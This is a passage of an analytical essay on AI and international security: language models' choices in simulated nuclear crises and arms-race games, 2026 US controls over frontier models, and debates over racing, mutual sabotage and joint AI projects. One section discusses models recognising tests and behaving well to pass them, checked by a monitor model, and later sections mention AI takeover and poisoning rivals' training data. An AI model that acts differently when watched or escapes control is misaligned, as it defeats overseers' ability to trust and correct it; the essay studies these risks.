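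All three companies have since released much stronger models, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when Payne published. The results may not hold for newer models.

### Advice on single decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice, without giving them a rival or a score. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. About half concerned escalation in a crisis, and the rest dealt with arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to start a nuclear programme. Eight American and Chinese models, which have also since been superseded, chose from fixed lists of options. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

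Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer version of the Claude model in Payne's games, never did. Payne's figures count games rather than decisions, which explains part of the contrast. A player that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly Payne's average. That is still far below the 64–86% in the table, so most of the difference probably comes from the scoring, the presence of a rival and the length of the crisis.

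Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion, and a competent adviser would take that into account, so these differences aren't necessarily prejudice.

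The models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek's model was the least consistent, mixing nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42% of questions. An official who asked a question only once could easily mistake a chance answer for the model's consistent advice.

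Wording had a smaller effect than the choice of country. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 for both GPT-5.2 and GLM, a model from China's Zhipu, but made no significant difference for the other five. The language a model reasons in may matter more. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

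On arms control, GLM declined to cooperate in 72% of answers and Google's Gemini in 69%, while GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56%. The models could only choose to cooperate or not. When the researchers repeated a few questions and let models propose something else, 14 of the 24 answers on arms control did so, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. Similarly, a state in a trust problem would join an agreement if it could be sure that its rival would too. An answer of "do not cooperate" may therefore reflect only the lack of guarantees, rather than an inclination to race.

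At least 99% of each model's answers advised against building nuclear weapons, whichever country the advice was for. One of those countries was South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons and later dismantled them. The models' answers are therefore closer to what most diplomats would recommend than to a prediction of what states will do.

### Racing and holding back

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI models handle the games that theorists use to describe arms races. GPT-5.1 was used to turn published descriptions of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a known game. In one story, a prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits.

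The table shows how often each model reached the best joint result when it played both sides. In the game of chicken, each side wants the other to give way, but both do worst if neither does. The stories also cover subjects such as medicine and elections, so the rates are not specific to weapons.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust problem | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
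| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A player who cared only about its own payoff would always race in a prisoner's dilemma, which rewards racing, but might well hold back in a trust problem, where restraint can be stable. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this pattern, but GPT-5.2 held back more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the trust problem. GPT-5.2 may have responded more to the moral content of the stories than to the payoffs. When the researchers removed the stories and left only numbers, models chose the self-interested option in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

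Researchers who use AI models to find out whether two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust problem could get different answers depending on which model they choose and how they describe the game.

Cobben and colleagues also tested ways to improve the results. The best was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side, which raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. But in chicken, contracts raised the share of games in which neither side gave way from 6% to 38%, and messages raised it to 26%. When a model learned that the other side would give way, it often pressed ahead. A promise of restraint can therefore tempt a rival that would rather win, even though it can reassure one that wants to hold back. GPT-5.2's rivals in Payne's games had exploited its restraint in a similar way.

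### Whether the players treat the crisis as real

A model may treat a simulated crisis as fiction and write what a leader in a thriller would do. Some of the reasoning in Payne's games supports this. Claude justified one escalation by noting that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", which sounds more like a player citing the rules of a game than a president citing an intelligence briefing. The leaders were also familiar characters, since the young president educated at Harvard and the unpredictable party boss of humble origins closely resemble John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev.

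Payne had each model play both leaders, and each kept its own style in either role, so the characters don't explain why the models differed. They could still help explain why all three escalated so readily, since much of the fiction and strategic writing about the Cold War focuses on how a nuclear war might start.

Cobben and colleagues checked for a related problem, that a model might recognise a test and behave well to pass it. They had another AI model read the reasoning of ten of the tested models for signs of this. It found them in 0.34% of cases on average, and in no more than 2% for any model. This is some reassurance that the models were not behaving well just to pass the test. But a model can recognise a test, as frontier models often do, without writing that down. The check would also miss a model that treated the task as helping to write a story, because it would not be trying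 to pass a test.

A more direct test would present the same crisis as a game, as the plot of a novel and as a request from a real ministry, and compare the answers. If the answers matched, the objection would be much weaker.

Human players also know that the crisis is not real, which may make them bolder than they would be in office, or more careful if colleagues are watching. But the officials in the European exercises had at least worked in government and brought its habits and rivalries with them.

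The objection is weaker for simulations of how an AI model would behave as an adviser. Language models already summarise intelligence for officers who choose targets. A ministry that consulted one in a real crisis would send it a written description and a list of options, much like the questions from Jensen and colleagues, and the model might be unable to distinguish the real crisis from a test.

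## Case reports: one state controls access to the strongest models

In 2026 the US government made decisions about who could use the strongest American models and for what. Unlike decisions in simulated crises, these had real consequences for companies, courts and allies. Three of these episodes offer the most direct evidence on whether other countries could trust one state to control frontier AI.

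### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree on renewing a contract for Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", including in its most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief* reported that the Pentagon called the limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both uses.

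That answer was only partly right. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. So a lawful use could still be one that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

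When the talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk, MeriTalk reported. Officials normally reserve that label for firms linked to opponents such as China. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

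Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the ban while the case continued. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusted a supplier could simply stop buying from it (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

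In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that neither the Constitution nor the law the government had invoked allowed it to "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation under a different law in the Washington court. Soon afterwards Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that the company remained a designated supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Yet in late September Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, and by December the company was working closely with the government on some of its most sensitive findings. The agencies involved included the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

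Swingle had a reasonable point about red lines, because a commander can't easily plan around software whose maker may add new restrictions, and nobody elected Amodei. But refusing to buy a product is very different from labeling its maker a security threat, and Lin based the ruling on that difference. The case also shows that one company's limits can achieve little when its competitors are willing to take the contract.

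Anthropic's red line on surveillance protected only Americans, so foreigners had little stake in that argument. The limit on autonomous weapons would have protected people anywhere, but it would not have covered the strike on the Minab school, because officers approved it.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

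Ten days later the government required a licence anyway. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5, its strongest model, to a small group because of fears about hacking, and had just released a limited version called Claude Fable 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed letter", which lets the department require a single firm to get an export licence for something the general rules don't cover. Anthropic now needed permission before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

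Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter. Anthropic complied the same day by switching off both models for all its customers, including Americans (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). It presumably could not quickly check every user's nationality.

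Export law had previously restricted technology transfers. Lutnick used it to control who could use a model that stayed on American computers, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter when it sent it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

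The department first allowed access for selected "trusted partners", then ended the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored the models the next day. It was not clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the 19-day shutdown addressed a real danger or officials had overreacted.

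The shutdown followed months of hostility between Anthropic and the administration, so it could look like a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. But OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about the models themselves too. The public record doesn't explain why the government gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request.

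Lawfare's analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice. The system is also largely secret. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, Axios has since compared the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reported that the administration rejected or pulled back several models.

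### What the shutdown meant for allies

The June letter applied to all foreign nationals, whether a British doctor or a Russian intelligence officer. On 17 June, while the models were still offline, Amodei attended a working lunch with the G7 leaders in Evian, France. Citizens of the six G7 countries other than the United States had lost access five days earlier because of a decision by an official they had not elected.

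Four months before the shutdown, the American delegation in New Delhi had promised its partners "sovereign AI". The shutdown showed the limits of that offer. The table lists the main ways a government can obtain a capable model and what Washington could still withhold.

| Source of the model | What Washington could withhold | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| American model used over the internet | All access, within hours | Complete dependence on one foreign government |
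| American model installed in a local data centre | New versions, and possibly the licence to keep using it | Few developers will hand over their strongest models |
| Chinese open-weight model | New American chips to run it on | Some months behind, and may repeat Chinese censorship |
| Model built at home | New American chips to train and run it on | Expensive, and probably weaker |

Of these options, only a Chinese open-weight model is both nearly as strong as the American models and impossible to switch off from abroad. An American order meant to keep AI away from China's military could therefore make Chinese models more attractive to America's friends.

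The shutdown's effect on allied plans is hard to measure. Many governments were already looking for alternatives to American and Chinese suppliers because they feared relying on either in a more hostile world. Britain and India had chosen to build up their own computing well before June. European and Asian companies were also benefiting from higher defence spending, part of which goes to AI with both civilian and military uses. The shutdown gave supporters of these plans a concrete example, but a budget increase that a government justified by citing the shutdown would be much better evidence of a reaction than speeches about sovereignty.

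Most allies also can't respond quickly. A country that decided in July 2026 to build a frontier model would need chips, electricity, engineers and several years of funding, and would keep using American models in the meantime.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, bank payments and state secrets private. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. Newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

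The US government learned of the weaknesses first. The companies said they had reported them promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they have not named the affected algorithms.

| Who | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The weaknesses themselves | From the companies, on dates they have not published |
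| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | That a new and valid discovery affects algorithms in use | Through classified American channels |
| Cloudflare, an American internet company | That the matter is serious | A briefing, by its chief executive's account |
| Everyone else | That weaknesses exist, but not where | The American warning of 2 December |

Three American agencies responsible for cybersecurity, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, wrote in the public warning that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to the post-quantum standards.

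These messages were hard to reconcile, and Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing unrelated research on the newer standards. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. An American official told Axios that "the world is not ending" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was "new" and "valid". He declined to identify the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, but its cybersecurity agency still referred these questions to the American agency.

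The British prime minister's office endorsed the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should switch by the end of 2030. The European Commission said it shared the American concerns, and German authorities did not rule out shortening their deadlines (Claessens, *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, 2026). All these governments had to plan for a danger that the United States had publicly described only in general terms.

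### What the NSA reportedly asked for

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had almost stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The sources, two people who spoke anonymously, said the agency was also considering rules that would:

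- require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry;
- limit what commercial customers could do to find weaknesses with AI;
- give the NSA a "first look" at any significant finding.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A request limited to code-breaking would be consistent with that denial.

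OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". His support is somewhat more credible because the pause affected his own company. But it is also less surprising because OpenAI depends on the same government for contracts and permission to release its models.

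European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their own digital security, according to *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026). The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so a first look at a weakness would give it a chance to use the weakness before other countries could repair it. The Europeans have reason to worry, because from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments around the world, including friendly ones.

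There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited the new weaknesses. It urged people to replace the vulnerable systems, which would make those people harder to spy on. But Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses. Soghoian also argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws favours secrecy, and that the civilian agency NIST should inform the public instead.

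### Shafi Goldwasser's case against slowing research

The strongest objection to a pause came from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner. In her Fortune article of 4 December, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she argued for careful disclosure but against slowing legitimate research. Nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a country that stops looking for weaknesses may let its adversaries find the next one first.

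Anthropic and OpenAI quoted this argument with approval, and added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attacks. Both companies want to keep doing the research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than Goldwasser's. The discovery itself is better evidence, because two laboratories found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and others with similar models could probably do the same. The public warning has also made them aware that there are weaknesses to find.

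One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers worked at full speed throughout, a two-month pause would erase about two-thirds of that lead. Those estimates are of general ability, though, and American companies' unreleased models may be further ahead in cryptography.

Secrecy would also have to last a long time to protect everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is four years away, about 16 times as long as the 90-day lead. About 70% of Britain's internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, so it is better protected than the deadline alone would imply, but many older systems will remain exposed for years.

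Goldwasser's argument still allows a laboratory to search for weaknesses, tell the people who must fix them, and keep the method of attack secret until they have done so. Deciding whom to tell is harder. One of Reuters' sources said that, under the rules the NSA is considering, a foreign cryptographer could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The United States would then lose help from some of the people best able to repair the damage.

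A pause may still be sensible for a few weeks, while officials work out how serious a discovery is, but it becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. In the 1990s Washington tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, and eventually gave up. Soghoian expects the same result this time, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

### Speed, secrecy and accountability at home

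Defenders of control by one state can point to how fast it worked in June. Lutnick sent a letter and the models were offline the same day, whereas a committee of allied governments might have spent weeks agreeing on the wording. If Russian or Chinese intelligence had been about to misuse Mythos, that delay could have mattered. But the same speed let officials cut off every foreigner, including allies, without a formal interagency review, and then reverse the decision in under three weeks.

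The companies and the government had mixed success with secrecy. They kept the methods of attack from the public, which probably protected people in every country. But journalists at several news organisations uncovered parts of the story within days, and the contradictory warnings caused some of the harm that secrecy was meant to prevent.

Accountability is the best argument for putting this power in a democracy. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won in one court, a House committee questioned Kessler, and the government did not close down the newspapers that exposed the NSA's requests. These checks existed, although they worked slowly and the people carrying them out often lacked documents.

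These safeguards mostly protected Americans. Lin's ruling protected an American company's right to criticise its government. A French hospital that lost access to Fable in June had no vote in American elections, no minister to question in Congress and little prospect of winning in an American court. Good oversight at home can reassure foreigners that a government will follow its own laws, but those laws may give foreigners' interests very little weight. An ally may find this tolerable so long as its interests match Washington's, but a rival's interests do not. An official in Beijing who reads that the NSA gets the first look at new ways of breaking codes has good reason to want a Chinese laboratory to find them too.

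### What three American cases leave open

All three episodes happened within a year, under one president, and involved Anthropic. A different administration might have consulted allies before the June letter, or might have been just as secretive and better at avoiding leaks. These are also only the cases that became public. Officials and companies may have settled other disputes quietly, with better or worse results.

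Nobody outside the government can tell whether the June shutdown stopped an attack, and the cryptographic weaknesses may be less useful to attackers than officials feared. No group of states has ever jointly controlled access to a frontier model, so the evidence can show that control by one state harms outsiders, but not that shared control would harm them less.

Much less is known about how China directs its laboratories, though published rules show some of its powers. Providers of public chatbots must register them and pass a security assessment. Since 2021, technology companies have also had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and the rules restrict sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners. The reporting requirement resembles the first look that the NSA reportedly wants, but it covers flaws in products and may not cover a weakness in the underlying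 mathematics.

Chinese officials have also reportedly used informal pressure. In addition to the travel warnings to AI researchers, they encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, according to a 2025 Financial Times report. Beijing's draft export controls would also give it formal power over which models companies may install abroad. This evidence does not show whether Chinese intelligence agencies examine unreleased models or have ever told a laboratory to stop a line of research. Moonshot's public releases show that Beijing tolerates openness for now. But a Chinese company that objected to a secret order would be unlikely to sue the defence ministry, and outsiders might never learn of the order.

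## Who should hold the most capable systems: the competing arguments

Superintelligence would give whoever controlled it far more power than American officials used in the June shutdown. Writers on AI strategy disagree about who, if anyone, should have it. Their five main answers are that one state or alliance should keep a lead, rivals should deter each other by threatening sabotage, many states should build it together, everyone should get it, or nobody should build it until someone can show it is safe.

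The lists below give the numbered premises behind each answer. Some premises depend on values. Others are empirical, so evidence could support or undermine them, though many of these are forecasts that nobody can test yet.

### One state or alliance keeps a lead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both argued that democracies should lead in AI. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to secure its supply of chips, slow its adversaries' access to them and achieve "robust military superiority", while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition.

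1. Superintelligence may arrive within years and would give the state that controls it a decisive strategic advantage. (Empirical, but a forecast.)
2. If democracies hold back, an authoritarian state will get there first. (Empirical.)
3. Democracies would use the advantage better. (Partly a value judgement and partly a prediction about particular governments.)
4. A state with a comfortable lead can slow down to make its AI safe, but a state with a rival close behind cannot. (Empirical.)

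Aschenbrenner suggested using part of the lead for extra work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its designers intend. The corner-cutting models partly support this, since a leader that is far enough ahead can take precautions without being overtaken.

The American lead looks too small for the plan. Most recent estimates put it between three and eight months, and no single company holds it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have overtaken one another within weeks, so a company that stopped for three months of testing would fall behind an American competitor before it fell behind a Chinese one. To use the national lead for safety, the US government would have to slow all its companies at once, which Trump has refused to do. The claim that China would otherwise build the most capable systems first is also uncertain, because China is not visibly running a crash programme.

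### How a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) works out what else would follow from the racers' own assumptions about military advantage and survival.

A lead in AI would let one state dominate its rivals only if the military advantage came suddenly and overcame nuclear deterrence. If the advantage grew gradually, rivals would keep pace or intervene before the leader pulled away. And a state that could still destroy some of the leader's cities would not be at its mercy. A Chinese government that understood this would see an American project to gain such an advantage as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited.

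Katzke and Futerman find only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and each weakens the case for racing:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. In that case China isn't racing to build it, so the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States hides its project. This is unlikely to work for a project that needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many people.
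- China expects to win. The race must then be close, which leaves the United States no lead to spend on safety.

Espionage creates a similar dilemma. The United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal its system, but China has more reason to attack if they can't.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of the AI system it had built. The sudden jump in capability that would let the state overwhelm other armies would also leave little time to adapt safety methods designed for weaker systems. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers could also defeat its owner's army. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their fellow citizens.

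The argument against racing overlooks the possibility that Chinese companies could approach superintelligence while their government still dismissed it as science fiction. An American government might race to guard against that. Supporters of racing can also partly answer the concern about attack with the example of nuclear weapons. Only the United States had them from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union did not go to war to stop it building more. But Soviet spies helped end that monopoly, which supports the point about espionage.

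Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state might build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. The officials consider these outcomes equally bad, so building it is the safer choice for the United States. That would change if they were confident that China was holding back too, so Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in verification.

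### What winning would not solve

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question how much a winner would gain. Many supporters of racing believe that technical research can make AI do what its developers want. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, and alignment directly addresses only one of them:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- The people who control an obedient AI use it to dominate everyone else.
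- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AI first.
- Rapid changes disrupt one institution after another until society can't recover.
- Companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI to stay competitive, until people no longer have any real influence.

The remaining four need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. They could also occur years after the first human-level AI, so winning the race would not make a state safe.

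Racing also weakens technical safety research. Much of that research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to release, which are of little use to a developer who can't risk stopping. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Supporters of racing reply that faster progress gives researchers better models to study and AI assistants to help them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could help, but a developer in a race would be tempted to use those assistants to make AI more capable instead.

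They also doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage. Being one generation of AI ahead may not be enough, and a larger lead is hard to keep if rivals can steal the model. Security specialists rate AI companies' security on a five-level scale, and only the top level would stop a determined attack by a leading state. In 2025 most of these specialists thought the companies were at level two or three.

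Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They call that certainty unrealistic because, they argue, a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This empirical claim is central to their case, but no leading AI power has tested it.

### Rivals deter each other with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share many of these worries about racing but doubt that states would keep a treaty without the threat of force. They argue that the great powers are already in a situation the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate the others with AI can expect its rivals to disable its project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

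A state could begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt a rival's training data or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly use malicious code against a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving data centres underground to protect them would be slow and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

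In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reduces the argument to three empirical premises and gives a rough probability for each. For simplicity, the paper treats China as the saboteur.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. (70%.)
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. (60%.)
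3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. (60%.)

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that deterrence of this kind slows AI by six months or more. The inputs are one researcher's judgements, but even someone 80% sure of each premise would get only 51%.

#### Could a rival see the bid in time?

A nuclear attack is obvious when it happens, and Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the red line for MAIM. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new models. If the agents' share of the work keeps growing gradually, there may be no clear moment when a developer crosses the line.

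MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is circular. They expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that vague threats can work too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. That is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid.

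#### Would sabotage work?

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier copy after an attack. MIRI also notes that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither.

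*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes mutual sabotage as a possible default and cites precedents that include the Stuxnet attack on Iran, Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Neither Iran nor Germany could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and North Korea has built a nuclear arsenal anyway. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

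Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a bid for dominance would certainly fail.

#### Would it start a war?

If companies learn to stop spies and hackers, missiles may be the only way left to disable an AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was inside. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. Their reply is persuasive only if states would attack even without such steps, which is disputed. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring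 the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the proposal as an example of hype about military AI.

MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep their models away from terrorists, so security would have to be good enough to stop a criminal gang but not Chinese intelligence. Delaney says that a supporter of MAIM might not want companies to reach the highest security level.

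Researchers at RAND favour making AI harder to attack instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for a more resilient AI industry, drawing on the Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience gives a frightened rival less to gain from striking first. But it would also protect a state that really was trying to dominate the others, so this approach depends more on restraint than MAIM does.

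### Rivals build it together

A joint project would give the main rivals a share in the same system. Under a 2023 proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure laboratory would do the most advanced work, and the consortium's members would ban that work everywhere else.

1. States cut corners mainly because they fear one another, so partners would have less reason to hurry. (Empirical.)
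2. The members control enough of the world's advanced chips to prevent outsiders from building a rival system. (Empirical.)
3. They can share control without any one member stealing or seizing the system. (Empirical.)
4. It is fairer for many countries to govern superintelligence than for one to do so. (A value judgement.)

The evidence is strongest for controlling chips, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones and the United States and China own most of the computing power in Epoch AI's dataset. It is weakest for shared control. Supporters often compare a shared superintelligence project to CERN, the European physics laboratory, but CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A superintelligence project would have obvious military value and would need to keep its most important results secret.

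Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have suggested Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as another model. When it began in 1964, the United States held 61% of the votes. A large American share might persuade the United States to join a joint AI project, but it would probably deter China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second superintelligence would be much harder for a joint AI project to tolerate than a second satellite network was for the West.

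The main objection is that rivals would not trust each other enough to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues say that policymakers have shown less interest in this idea than in a national project. Rendall and colleagues see some of the same obstacles that defeated the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. Scientists who worked in the laboratory could also take its methods home, which would make a later race faster.

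Supporters can respond with more modest proposals. An international agency could set and enforce safety rules without building AI systems itself. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to keep their access to markets and government contracts. Rivals could also share only safety research, which Rendall and colleagues think might succeed where other plans fail. Sharing this research would make whoever deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it, but would not determine who deployed it first.

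### Everyone gets it

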